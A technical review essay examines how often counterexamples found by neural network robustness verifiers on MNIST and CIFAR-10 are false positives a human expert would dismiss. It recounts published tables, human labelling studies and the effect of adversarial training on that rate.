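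The network's answer can change much more easily, because the network can add up faint changes across the whole image. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so changing them all by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.05 × √784 = 1.4, slightly less than the distance from switching two pixels from black to white. But if a neuron gives every pixel a weight of 1 or −1, and all the changes push its input in the same direction, that input moves by 784 × 0.05, or about 39. A change that a person notices only as a slight haze can therefore change the network's label.

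At a larger budget, such as ε = 0.4, the strokes of the old digit can fade to 0.6 while those of a new digit rise to 0.4, so the two are almost equally visible. Tramèr and colleagues made images of this kind, and people read some of them as a different digit, even at ε = 0.3.

The reasoning for ε = 0.05 depends on MNIST's strong contrast. In a photograph, a fur pattern or a fold of cloth may differ from its surroundings by only a few percent. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16/255, or about 0.063, made a picture of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. Random noise of the same size had no such effect. They also cite a finding that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, where the usual upper budget is 8/255, about a third of that. False positives on clear photographs should therefore be less common at the usual budgets,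 though the finding doesn't rule them out.

### Are the classes too far apart for this to happen?

Yang and colleagues provide the main evidence that the perturbation budget is not the cause. For each training image in four datasets, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using ℓ∞ distance. They then repeated the search with randomly assigned labels. The distances below are the smallest in each dataset, and those for the true labels exclude the few duplicated or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.

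| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance, true labels | Smallest distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.000 |

Images with different true labels are always more than twice the usual ε apart, so the ε-balls around them never overlap. Test images are even further from training images of other classes.

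Yang and colleagues prove that this separation makes a perfectly robust classifier possible. Suppose that images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and that the classifier picks the class of the image nearest to the input. A seed is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After a change smaller than r, the image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so its label stays the same. Yang and colleagues also trained ordinary networks with access to the test images, and these networks correctly labelled at least 99.9% of the test images in MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 under attack.

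If a network can label every image in the dataset correctly and keep that label throughout the ball around each one, it seems a counterexample must be a fault in the network. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) goes further and treats the result as evidence that real-world objects of different classes are separated by a minimum distance larger than the usual ball.

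Yang and colleagues measured distances between images in a dataset. These distances do not show that a budget is safe, because that requires a lower limit on ε*(x). If the labels are right, the distance from x to the nearest differently labelled image in the dataset gives only an upper limit. ε*(x) depends on every image that a person could label, and this much larger set may contain an image of another class that is far closer to x.

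In MNIST, the smallest distance between images with different labels is 0.737, so a perfectly robust classifier can exist for any ε up to about 0.37. But people read some test images as a different digit after changes of only 0.3. The classifier in the proof would give those changed images their original label and be wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues explain that datasets are tidier than the set of images people can label. The MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so even an infinitely large dataset made in the same way might not contain the altered images. A verifier can use any image in the ball, whether or not it resembles the dataset. Yang and colleagues note that they measured samples, not the underlying distribution. They expect that close pairs from different classes may exist but are too rare to appear in the test sets.

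The random labels are another reason for caution, because the smallest distance between differently labelled CIFAR-10 images is still 0.125 with random labels, twice what the argument requires at the usual ε. Much of the separation must therefore come from how thinly the images are scattered rather than from differences between classes such as cats and dogs. The true labels do give larger minimum distances, as Yang and colleagues point out, but the average distance to the nearest differently labelled image on CIFAR-10 is almost the same, at 0.479 with the true labels and 0.476 with random ones.

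The ℓ∞ norm exaggerates the separation further, because it measures only the largest difference at any single pixel. Two handwritten copies of the same digit may be almost 1 apart if a stroke in one is a pixel further left. In MNIST, the average distance from an image to the nearest one with a different label is 0.990, so an untidy 4 that could pass for a 9 may be about as far from every 9 in the dataset as a perfect 4 is. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) adds that even when classes are well separated, an image can be closer to an image from another class than to images from its own.

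The objection is partly right at small budgets. A clear MNIST digit is unlikely to become another digit at ε = 0.1. Yang and colleagues trained networks on the test images, and their results suggest that most counterexamples around dataset images are avoidable. But the objection does not apply to ambiguous seeds, where local robustness still forbids a reasonable answer.

### One ε for every image

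Researchers usually fix ε in advance and apply it to every seed. Afzal and colleagues, for instance, took their budgets from the verification competition. This makes results comparable, but the budgets don't depend on what each image shows. ε*(x), however, varies from image to image. It is close to zero for a digit on the border between 4 and 9 and may be 0.3 or more for a bold 0. A budget small enough for the most ambiguous seed would be too small to test anything on the others.

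Under ℓ2, hiding a larger object takes a larger change. Suppose that hiding an object in a colour photograph means changing each of the object's colour values by 0.5. An object 10 pixels square has 300 values, so hiding it takes an ℓ2 change of 0.5 × √300, or about 8.7. An object 100 pixels square needs about 87. With ε = 20, the small object can disappear completely, but the robustness property still requires the network to give the original label.

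Under ℓ∞, whether a perturbation can erase an object depends on the object's contrast, not its size. A perturbation with ε = 0.05 can erase a digit of brightness 0.1 on a black background by lowering the strokes and raising the background to 0.05. At the same ε, a fully white digit barely changes.

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, object to a fixed ε for related reasons. It requires knowing an acceptable level of change in advance, and the result does not show how much change each image can tolerate. They instead used a verifier to estimate the largest ε at which the network is provably still correct for each image. They tested 12 ordinary MNIST networks with up to 100 training and 100 test images each, trying ε values from 0.001 to 0.399. For 11 of the networks, the estimates fitted a log-normal distribution, in which most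 values are fairly small and a few are much larger.

They also write this limit as ε*, but it describes the network, not the human labeller. The network's limit would largely match the labeller's only if they agreed on labels everywhere. Images whose labels were easy to change in one network tended to be easy to change in others, although the correlation was weaker for test images. This could happen because some seeds are ambiguous, or because the networks learned the same mistakes from the same training data. Someone would have to look at the images to tell which explanation is right.

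Choosing a separate ε for each image would help with these differences, but a single ball could still contain images that should get different labels. Tramèr and colleagues replace the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change of ℓ2 size 19. They then add random noise of the same size to the original photograph, and the noise is imperceptible. The network should change its answer for the pineapple and keep it for the noise, but a ball of radius 19 contains both images, so local robustness requires the same label for both.

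## How many reported counterexamples would an expert dismiss?

Afzal and colleagues tried to measure how common false positives are, and no other group seems to have repeated the measurement. They checked counterexamples by hand and found that about 11% were false positives for one small MNIST network and about 6% for one small CIFAR-10 network. The paper reports several other rates, some of which do not match its own tables.

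### The experiment

They drew 1,000 random images from each dataset and ran αβ-CROWN on three networks per dataset. The networks come from the verification competition VNN-COMP. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes its 2021 round. The MNIST networks were trained in the ordinary way and have two, four or six layers of 256 ReLUs each. The CIFAR-10 networks, called base, deep and wide, have between 3,172 and 6,756 ReLUs and were trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255.

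On MNIST the budgets were ε = 0.03 and ε = 0.05, the same as in the competition. On CIFAR-10 Afzal and colleagues used ε = 0.03 for every image, which they say also matches the competition. But according to Bak and colleagues, the 2021 benchmark gave each CIFAR-10 image its own budget, chosen to make it hard both to find a counterexample and to prove robustness. A budget of 0.03 is almost four times the perturbation size the networks were trained to withstand. αβ-CROWN proved robustness for only 37 of 2,404 CIFAR-10 cases and found counterexamples in 2,231.

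An ensemble of classifiers served as the oracle in place of an expert, so that nobody had to look at thousands of images. For MNIST, the ensemble had nine classifiers and accepted any label that at least three of them chose. For CIFAR-10, it had 13 classifiers and a threshold of four. If five of the nine MNIST classifiers label an altered image 4, three label it 9 and one labels it 7, the ensemble accepts 4 and 9. The counterexample is then a false positive if the tested network labels the image 9, and a true positive if the network labels it 7.

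Afzal and colleagues chose thresholds of roughly 30% as a compromise. A higher threshold would allow little difference of opinion, while a very low one would let a single bad classifier add a label.

### Recounting the tables

Below, FP means a counterexample that the ensemble judged to be a false positive. The percentages are calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Network | ε | Seeds with a result | Counterexamples | FP | FP rate |
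|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.03 | 993 | 695 | 48 | 6.9% |
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.05 | 993 | 881 | 49 | 5.6% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.03 | 926 | 340 | 30 | 8.8% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.05 | 926 | 584 | 33 | 5.7% |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 0.03 | 840 | 313 | 16 | 5.1% |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 0.05 | 840 | 507 | 14 | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, base | 0.03 | 667 | 615 | 12 | 1.95% |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 0.03 | 737 | 691 | 18 | 2.6% |
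| CIFAR-10, wide | 0.03 | 1,000 | 925 | 45 | 4.9% |

Afzal and colleagues report headline rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, but these match only the first network in each group, at ε = 0.03. Over all the runs, the ensemble classified 190 of 3,320 MNIST counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (3.4%) as false positives. The MNIST rate is still higher, but it falls from about 3.5 times the CIFAR-10 rate to about 1.7 times.

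Even that gap depends on the denominator. The verifier found a counterexample for 93% of the CIFAR-10 seeds but 60% of the MNIST ones. As a share of all seeds with a result, false positives are almost equally common on the two datasets, at 3.4% on MNIST and 3.1% on CIFAR-10. Ambiguous MNIST digits may account for some of the gap, but the large CIFAR-10 budget could also explain much of it, because if a network fails around nearly every seed, most of its counterexamples will come from clear images.

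The MNIST runs show the same effect. Raising the budget from ε = 0.03 to ε = 0.05 increased the number of counterexamples on the three networks from 1,348 to 1,972, but the number of false positives only rose from 94 to 96. This fits the earlier argument that at these budgets false positives come from digits that were already ambiguous. The larger budget mostly added failures on clear digits, so the false positive rate fell from 7.0% to 4.9%.

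Each row should add up to about 1,000 seeds, but six of the nine fall clearly short, and the base CIFAR-10 network is missing a third of its images. Afzal and colleagues do not explain why. They may have left out seeds that the network misclassified, as Afzal did in a separate MNIST experiment. But then the wide network would have had to classify all 1,000 photographs correctly, which is hard to believe when other CIFAR-10 networks in the same competition had accuracies between 63% and 77%. If misclassified seeds stayed only in the wide network's row, they could account for part of its higher rate. Without that network, the CIFAR-10 rate is 30 of 1,306, or 2.3%.

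Pooling also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If all three MNIST networks were tested on the same 1,000 digits at both budgets, a single untidy 4 could account for up to six of the 190 false positives.

### Checking the ensemble by hand

All of these rates assume that the ensemble judges images as an expert would. Afzal and colleagues tested this by looking at all 1,310 counterexamples for the two-layer MNIST network at ε = 0.03 and the base CIFAR-10 network. On MNIST, they reclassified 13 of the ensemble's 48 false positives as true positives, and 44 of its 647 true positives as false positives. On CIFAR-10, they reclassified 4 of 12 false positives and 27 of 603 true positives.

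| Ensemble's view of the new label | Human view | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | 35 | 8 |
| Accepts | Rejects | 13 | 4 |
| Rejects | Accepts | 44 | 27 |
| Rejects | Rejects | 603 | 576 |
| Total | | 695 | 615 |

The corrected number of MNIST false positives is 35 + 44 = 79 of 695, or 11.4%. The paper's printed rate is 12.86%, which is probably an arithmetic error, because no whole number of images out of 695 gives that percentage (89 gives 12.81% and 90 gives 12.95%). It also adds up to more than 100% with the printed true positive rate of 88.63%, which is correct (616 of 695). For CIFAR-10, the corrected number is 8 + 27 = 35 of 615, or 5.7%. The paper has 5.65% in one place and 5.67% in another, but the difference is negligible.

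The ensemble missed most of the false positives. It detected 35 of the 79 on MNIST (44%) and 8 of the 35 on CIFAR-10 (23%). Of the counterexamples it flagged as false positives, about 73% were correct on MNIST and 67% on CIFAR-10.

Most counterexamples are true positives, so a rule that called every one of them a bug would have agreed with the human check 89% of the time on MNIST and 94% on CIFAR-10. The ensemble agreed 92% and 95% of the time. On CIFAR-10, its 13 classifiers improved on the rule by only four images out of 615.

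One likely reason for the misses is that each classifier votes only for its top-ranked label. Suppose all nine MNIST classifiers rank 4 first and 9 second for an untidy digit. The ensemble then accepts only 4, while a person might accept either. Lowering the threshold would not add 9, because no classifier voted for it.

The classifiers' training may also contribute. Six of the nine MNIST classifiers and nine of the 13 CIFAR-10 classifiers had robust training, which teaches a network to give the same output when an image changes slightly. Such classifiers will tend to vote for the seed's old label even when the new label has become reasonable too.

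The opposite error, in which the ensemble dismisses a real bug, was less common. It dismissed 13 of the 616 true positives on MNIST and 4 of the 580 on CIFAR-10. Under the usual MNIST threshold, this requires at least three classifiers to give the same wrong answer as the tested network, which is possible if they learned similar mistakes from the same training images.

The hand-checked runs also give a rough way to correct the others. If the ensemble made errors at the same rates in every run, an expert would dismiss about 11% of all the MNIST counterexamples and 7% of all the CIFAR-10 ones. Most of those would be images that the ensemble had called true positives and no person had checked. The MNIST figure may be too high, because the extra counterexamples at ε = 0.05 seem to come mainly from clear digits, where the ensemble has fewer false positives to miss.

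### How the search method could shift the rate

A ball that contains one counterexample usually contains many, but αβ-CROWN returns only one. The measured rate is the share of these returned images that are false positives. Another tool could produce a different rate, because the counterexamples around a given seed can include both false positives and real bugs. For example, around the digit that could be a 1 or a 7, the verifier found one image that the network classified as a 1 and another that it classified as an 8.

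Suppose that a network has counterexamples around 100 seeds. Around 5 of them, every counterexample is a false positive. Around another 30 there are both kinds, and around the remaining 65 there are only true positives. A tool that always happened to return a false positive where one existed would give a rate of 35%, and a tool that never did so unless it had no choice would give 5%. The network and the seeds are the same in both cases. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how wide the range is for a real network.)

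The order in which a tool tries the wrong labels affects which image it returns. Eager falsification, which Guo, Wan and colleagues propose in *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, splits the search into one problem for each wrong label, starts with the label that looks easiest to reach, and stops as soon as it finds a counterexample. Guo and colleagues estimate the order by computing bounds on the network's outputs, because they found that the label with the second-highest score on the seed is not always the easiest to reach. Adding the method to four verifiers made them up to about 200 times faster.

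If a network could be made to read an untidy 4 as either an 8 or a 9, a tool that tries the digits in numerical order would try 8 first and probably report a true positive. Eager falsification would probably try 9 first and report a false positive, assuming that 9 is the easier misreading for the network for the same reason it is for people. PGD should tend to do the same, because it follows the direction in which the margin falls fastest, which often leads to the closest rival. The speed-up would then come with a higher false positive rate, though Guo and colleagues were measuring running time and did not look into this.

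The starting point and stopping rule also matter. *networkVerificationOptions*, MathWorks' documentation for a MATLAB interface to αβ-CROWN, lists the defaults. The opening PGD attack has 64 random restarts of 100 steps each, changes a pixel by up to a quarter of ε per step, and stops at the first counterexample. A user can also run the attack later or skip it, in which case the counterexamples have to come from branch and bound.

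PGD starts from a random image in the ball, so its result already contains some noise and is generally not the closest counterexample to the seed. A search for the closest one would return a cleaner image that had barely crossed into the new class. A search that maximized the network's confidence in the new class would return an image further from the seed. The extra change might make a 4 look more like a 9, or it might only add haze that means nothing to a person, so it is hard to say whether an expert would dismiss more or fewer counterexamples. Afzal and colleagues do not report their attack settings or how many of their counterexamples came from PGD.

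Using only αβ-CROWN was a reasonable choice because it won the competition every year from 2021 to 2025 (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, *Clip-and-Verify*). But a tool that is good at finding counterexamples doesn't necessarily find typical ones. Running a second verifier on the same seeds, or keeping all the counterexamples from the 64 restarts, would show how much the choice matters.

### How precise are the hand-checked rates?

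If the seeds are a random sample, the usual 95% confidence intervals are about 9% to 14% for the two-layer MNIST network and 4% to 8% for the base CIFAR-10 network. These intervals account only for the random choice of seeds. Differences in human judgment could affect the rates more. Afzal and colleagues do not say how many people looked at each image, what instructions they had, whether they could see the ensemble's answer, or how often they disagreed. If a second person changed the verdict on 5% of the MNIST images, always in the same direction, the rate would become about 6% or 16%.

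Disagreement on that scale is plausible. The rate depends on the borderline images, and people accept a borderline image as a 9 more readily when asked "could this be a 9?" than when asked "what digit is this?". Having just seen that the network answered 9 might also make it easier for a person to see a 9 in the image.

The networks are small and not very accurate by current standards, and both datasets have only ten classes. A better network might have a higher false positive rate because it makes fewer mistakes on clear images. Experts might also accept more labels for photographs that show several objects, or in datasets with many similar classes. The two hand-checked rates are therefore weak evidence of how high or low the rate would be for a large modern classifier.

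Afzal's thesis, submitted in February 2026, has a longer chapter on the same experiments, but the chapter adds no measurements and reprints the original tables and the mismatched 12.86% and 88.63%. The thesis lists the 2025 workshop paper as the only publication of this work.

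## Do more robust networks produce more such counterexamples?

The networks that Afzal and colleagues checked by hand fail around most clear images, and these failures greatly outnumber the counterexamples an expert would dismiss. A more robust network fails around fewer clear images. Switching its label should also take a more meaningful change to the image, so the new label should look justified in a larger share of its remaining counterexamples.

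### How robust training changes the failures

The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training. At each step, the training program attacks the network with a few rounds of PGD, then adjusts it to label the attacked images correctly. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple mathematical model to explain how this training changes what a classifier relies on.

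In their model, each input has a label y, either +1 or −1, and many numerical features. The first equals y with a fixed probability, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is a random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. Since η is tiny, each is almost useless by itself, but averaging them cancels most of the randomness. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, the average has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label more than 99.99% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will rely on the average, because the first feature is right only 95% of the time.

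An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.08 can shift all the weak features against the label. This moves their mean from 0.04y to −0.04y, so their average almost always gives the wrong label. The same change can't alter the sign of the first feature, which is either 1 or −1. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for a standard type of linear classifier, adversarial training gives 95% accuracy with or without an attack, as long as the attacker can change each feature by less than 1. To lower that accuracy, an attacker has to change the first feature, the only one that is strong evidence of the label.

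In an image, the weak features are like a faint haze across many pixels, and the strong feature is something like the bar that distinguishes a 7 from a 1. If robust training stops the haze from changing the network's output, the false positive rate can rise just because the other failures disappear. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 seeds are so ambiguous that any reasonable network has a justified counterexample there. If a standard network fails around 900 seeds, those 40 make up about 4% of its counterexamples. If a robust network fails around 250, they make up 16%.

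Robust training could also increase the number of false positives. An attack on a standard network can use its whole perturbation budget to add haze, which leaves a clear digit clear. An attack on a robust network has to change strokes and edges, which may make the digit ambiguous. If a classifier were always right, every counterexample would be a false positive.

Tsipras and colleagues also saw the difference in images. PGD against standard networks produced what looked like noisy versions of the original photographs, while PGD against robust networks produced images that could often pass for members of another class. They showed example pictures but did not test human viewers, and they deliberately used budgets much larger than those in training. The pictures therefore show which way an attack moves an image, but not whether it can move the image far enough within an ordinary ball to justify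 a new label.

### The failures of a leading CIFAR-10 network

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge images attacked at an ordinary budget, ε = 8/255. The researchers trained a network with 366 million parameters, mostly on synthetic images. It correctly classified 93.68% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without an attack and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. That was the best robust accuracy at the time, and it left 2,629 images misclassified.

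Each of these images violates local robustness as defined by the dataset label, so it is a counterexample just like one found by a verifier. A failed attack doesn't prove that no counterexample exists, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on verified accuracy.

AutoAttack accuracy and proved accuracy can be close. One small CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, has 32.64% and 32.24% respectively at 8/255, which leaves about 40 of 10,000 test images with neither a counterexample nor a proof. But this network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. For a network with 366 million parameters, attacks are the practical way to collect counterexamples.

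Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images, choosing one of the ten classes for each and rating their confidence as low or high. The people also labelled the clean version of each image after the attacked one. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. 1,902 images were valid by this rule and 727, or 27.7%, were invalid. Leaving out the invalid images raised the network's accuracy to 7,371 of 9,273, or 79.49%.

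An invalid image is not necessarily a false positive. A false positive requires the expert to accept the network's new label, but the judges of an invalid image mostly just failed to see the original class. Only the images that Bartoldson and colleagues call deceptive closely match the definition of a false positive. Most people gave these images the same wrong label as the network, and the attack seemed to have added features of birds, deer or dogs that were absent from the clean photographs. Deceptive images make up 39% of the invalid images (about 284) and 11% of all the attack's successes. The remaining 443 or so invalid images were ambiguous, with no clearly recognisable object. An expert might accept the network's label for some of them and no label for others.

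The 11% could be too low. If one person and GPT-4 answered "horse" and the other two people answered "dog", the image counted as valid, even if an expert would have accepted the network's answer of "dog". The 11% could also be too high, because the judges had to pick a class for every image, so two people may have guessed the network's label without accepting it.

The attack also did not cause all 2,629 failures. The network's clean accuracy was 93.68%, so about 632 of the failures were photographs that it misclassified even when they were unaltered. If all the deceptive images came from the other 1,997, they would make up about 14% of that group. The attack clearly affected people too, whose average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones.

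GPT-4, one of the judges, gave the original label for only 44% of the attacked images. A current model would probably recognise more of them, so the rule would count fewer as invalid. The three human judges all belonged to the team running the study, and Bartoldson and colleagues describe the small number of judges as a limitation.

Bartoldson and colleagues also used hundreds of training runs to predict how far robust accuracy could rise. The predicted accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect synthetic data. The people they tested would have averaged 90.46% on the whole attacked test set, assuming they got every image right that the network did. The researchers see the similar figures as evidence that invalid images cause the limit. The similarity could be partly a coincidence, because the attack chose those images to fool one particular network.

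If they are right, false positives should make up a much larger share of failures as networks improve. A network with 90% robust accuracy would fail on only 1,000 test images. If 727 of those were invalid, the invalid share would be 73% instead of 28%. However, an attack on the better network would produce different images, so we can't assume that 727 would still be invalid.

### Has robust accuracy improved since?

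Progress since 2024 has been small. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reported 75.28% accuracy after adding an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' network. The operation replaces feature values close to their average with the average. This blocks small changes, but it also makes the gradient zero, so an ordinary gradient attack has no gradient to follow there. A stronger attack that works around the zero gradient reduced the figure on RobustBench to 73.10%. AutoAttack had therefore missed counterexamples for at least 218 test images.

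The original network still ranked first on the leaderboard in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives it the same rank in June. The leaderboard may be out of date, though, because *VanillaBench* (2026) uses 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks from it and none was published after 2024. The highest figure that no stronger attack is known to have reduced is 74.97%, reported in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025). Nobody seems to have asked people to judge that network's failures, so the 2024 study remains the best evidence about a highly robust CIFAR-10 network.

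### Robust and standard networks compared directly

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared the effects of attacks on four networks with the same architecture, one standard and three made robust by adversarial training at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For each network, they ran PGD on photographs from nine broad categories, such as dogs, birds and insects. Online participants saw each altered photograph for 200 milliseconds, then picked one of the nine categories.

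At an ℓ2 budget of 30, the attack on the network trained at a budget of 3 changed about 90% of human answers, while the attack on the standard network had little effect on people. The short viewing time probably doesn't explain this, because the results were much the same from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

A changed human answer doesn't prove a false positive, since the participant and the network may have switched to different categories. A second experiment is closer to the definition of a false positive because the attack aimed at one chosen category. At the same budget, participants picked that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target category, with the same limit on the change, had almost no effect on their choices. The robust network therefore helped PGD find changes that were unusually persuasive for their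 size.

But a budget of 30 is far larger than those used in verification. Each photograph has 150,528 colour values, so spreading the full budget evenly changes each value by 30/√150,528, or about 0.077. That is roughly 20 brightness steps, compared with 2 to 8 in the usual CIFAR-10 tests. The attack can also concentrate the change enough to hide a small object.

At smaller budgets, people were much harder to persuade. With the best network as a guide, the chance that they chose the target category passed 10% at a budget of about 9. A common test budget for robust ImageNet classifiers is 4/255 under ℓ∞, which keeps every image of this size within about 6.1 of the seed in ℓ2. So this attack would probably have persuaded few people within that test budget.

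Gaziv and colleagues also found that a change had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as it disrupted a second robust network. So over a range of budgets, a robust network often switches its label while most people still see the original category. Most counterexamples in that range are real errors.

More robust training did not always help. The network trained at a budget of 10 was a less effective guide for disrupting people's perception of images than the one trained at 3. One possible reason is that training attacks can change what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues show a training image labeled "horse" that an attack had made look partly like a dog. A larger training budget would create more of these images, and might teach the network to ignore changes that people notice.

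### Robust networks still make unjustified mistakes

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues show that robust networks are still far from matching human judgment. They took four of the best robust ImageNet classifiers and searched for images on which two of them confidently disagreed. A search program controlled an image generator, adjusting each picture until one classifier labeled it, for example, a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of the 1,008 images.

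Each classifier matched individual human answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. The average over the four classifiers had to be about 50%, however good they were, because the two classifiers being compared always gave opposite answers and people had to choose one of them. The narrow range does show that none of the four was much closer to people than the others.

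A better test used 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust networks can therefore reject an answer that people largely agree on, and such a counterexample would be a true positive. The study can't show how often this happens in verification, because the images were not small changes to a seed and the search selected them for disagreement.

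Reznik and colleagues also describe earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that partly supports the mechanism. It used images made so that two networks would classify them differently. When one network was standard and the other robust, people tended to agree with the robust one. When both were robust, people often could not recognise anything in the image.

The other recent human evidence is less useful. Fort (2025) showed a lecture audience two images attacked at 8/255 (*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*). The audience agreed with the classifier that a house was a road and that a picture of the sea was a mountain. This confirms that false positives can occur at that budget, but we cannot estimate their rate from two selected images and a short list of possible answers. Researchers also disagree about how robust the classifier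 is. For *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether images had been altered. Their answers do not show whether the new label was acceptable, because someone can notice an alteration and still see the original object.

### How to isolate the effect of robustness

Afzal and colleagues and Bartoldson and colleagues both studied CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 0.03. The false positive rate was about 6% for the less robust network and 11% for the more robust one, which fits the prediction. But false positives made up a smaller share of all seeds for the more robust network, at about 2.8% (about 284 of 10,000) compared with 5.2% (35 of 667). Its false positive rate was apparently higher because it had fewer other failures.

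Even this comparison is unreliable, because one group asked people whether the new label was acceptable and the other asked them to name the object. The groups also used different search programs, and their networks differed in size, accuracy and training data. Gaziv and colleagues avoided most of these problems by varying only the training, but they used a different dataset and allowed much larger perturbations. Together the studies suggest that the false positive rate rises with robustness, but they don't show how much of the rise is due to robustness itself.

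A better experiment would use several networks with the same architecture and training data, differing only in training budget, for example 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The networks should be small enough for a verifier to settle most cases. Researchers would then run the same verifier with the same settings and test budget on seeds that every network classifies correctly. People who don't know which network an image came from, or what label that network gave it, would mark every label they consider acceptable. Some of the images should be unaltered seeds or seeds with random noise, to measure how often people accept a second label without an attack.

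The results should include both the share of counterexamples that are false positives and the number of false positives per 1,000 seeds. Comparing the networks only on seeds where all of them have counterexamples would also help. If the false positive rate still rises with the training budget on those shared seeds, robust training must be changing the kind of counterexample the verifier finds. If the rate rises only across the full set of seeds, it is probably because failures on clear images disappear.

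Reliably distinguishing a rate of 6% from one of 11% would take about 500 counterexamples per network. A network that fails on around a quarter of its seeds would need about 2,000 seeds to produce that many, and several people would have to look at each counterexample.

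## Does dismissing a counterexample clear the network?

Dismissing a counterexample does not clear the network, because the expert has judged only one image. Local robustness is a claim about every image in the ball, so a verifier can refute it with one counterexample and stop without checking the rest of the ball.

The rules of the annual verification competition reflect this. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) explains that each property file describes a counterexample. A tool proves the property by showing that no input fits the description, and refutes it by producing an input that does. A valid counterexample earns ten points, the same as a proof, and a second one for the same property earns nothing.

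### A bad counterexample and a wrong verdict

The verifier and the expert are interested in different claims about the ball around a seed image x₀:

- The verdict "violated" means that some x′ in the ball has N(x′) ≠ N(x₀).
- The network has a bug that the expert would recognise if some x′ in the ball has N(x′) ≠ N(x₀) and also N(x′) ∉ O(x′).

A false positive shows that the network violates the robustness property, but not that it has a bug an expert would recognize. Another image in the same ball may show both. From the expert's point of view, the verdict is therefore wrong only if every counterexample in the ball is a false positive.

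Telling the verifier to skip the dismissed image would achieve little, since it could change one pixel by a tiny amount and return almost the same picture. Skipping a whole region around the image is not much better, because even cutting each pixel's interval in half would divide an MNIST ball into 2^784 boxes, and the expert would have dismissed only one of them. Ruling out a label is more practical.

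### Searching for a label outside the accepted set

Afzal and colleagues do this with a property they call ensemble-guided local robustness. Let E(x₀) be the set of labels that the ensemble accepts for the seed. The network has the property at x₀ if its label for every image in the ball, including the seed, belongs to E(x₀). To refute it, the verifier looks for an image x′ in the ball and a label i outside E(x₀) such that

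f_i(x′) ≥ f_j(x′) for every j in E(x₀).

A label outside the set must therefore score at least as high as every label inside it. Suppose the network classifies the seed as a 7 and the ensemble accepts 1 and 7. The logits below are invented, and all other labels score lower.

| Image | Logit for 1 | Logit for 7 | Logit for 8 | Violates local robustness | Violates the guided property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
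| A | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.6 | Yes | No |
| B | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 | Yes | Yes |

The guided search is harder to express than the usual one. For local robustness, it's enough that any one of nine rival labels overtakes the 7. Here there are eight rivals, and one of them has to beat both the 1 and the 7. Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, explain that most verifiers work best when the conditions on the output are joined only by "and" or only by "or". Their solution is to add a few layers to the network that calculate the condition. For the label 8, such a layer could compute

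ReLU(f₁ − f₈) + ReLU(f₇ − f₈),

which is zero exactly when 8 scores at least as high as both accepted labels. It gives 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 for image A and 0 for image B. Further layers combine the results for the different rivals, with a small approximation error. For the ensemble-guided property, the earlier team modified the verifier instead.

Afzal and colleagues show two digits on which the guided search changed the outcome:

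| Network's label for the seed | Labels the ensemble accepts | Label found by the usual search | Label found by the guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1, 7 | 1 | 8 |
| 9 | 4, 9 | 4 | 8 |

An expert might well dismiss the first image in each row. If the expert then declared the network sound around that seed, they would miss an image that the network classifies as an 8. Afzal and colleagues count both images classified as 8s as true positives.

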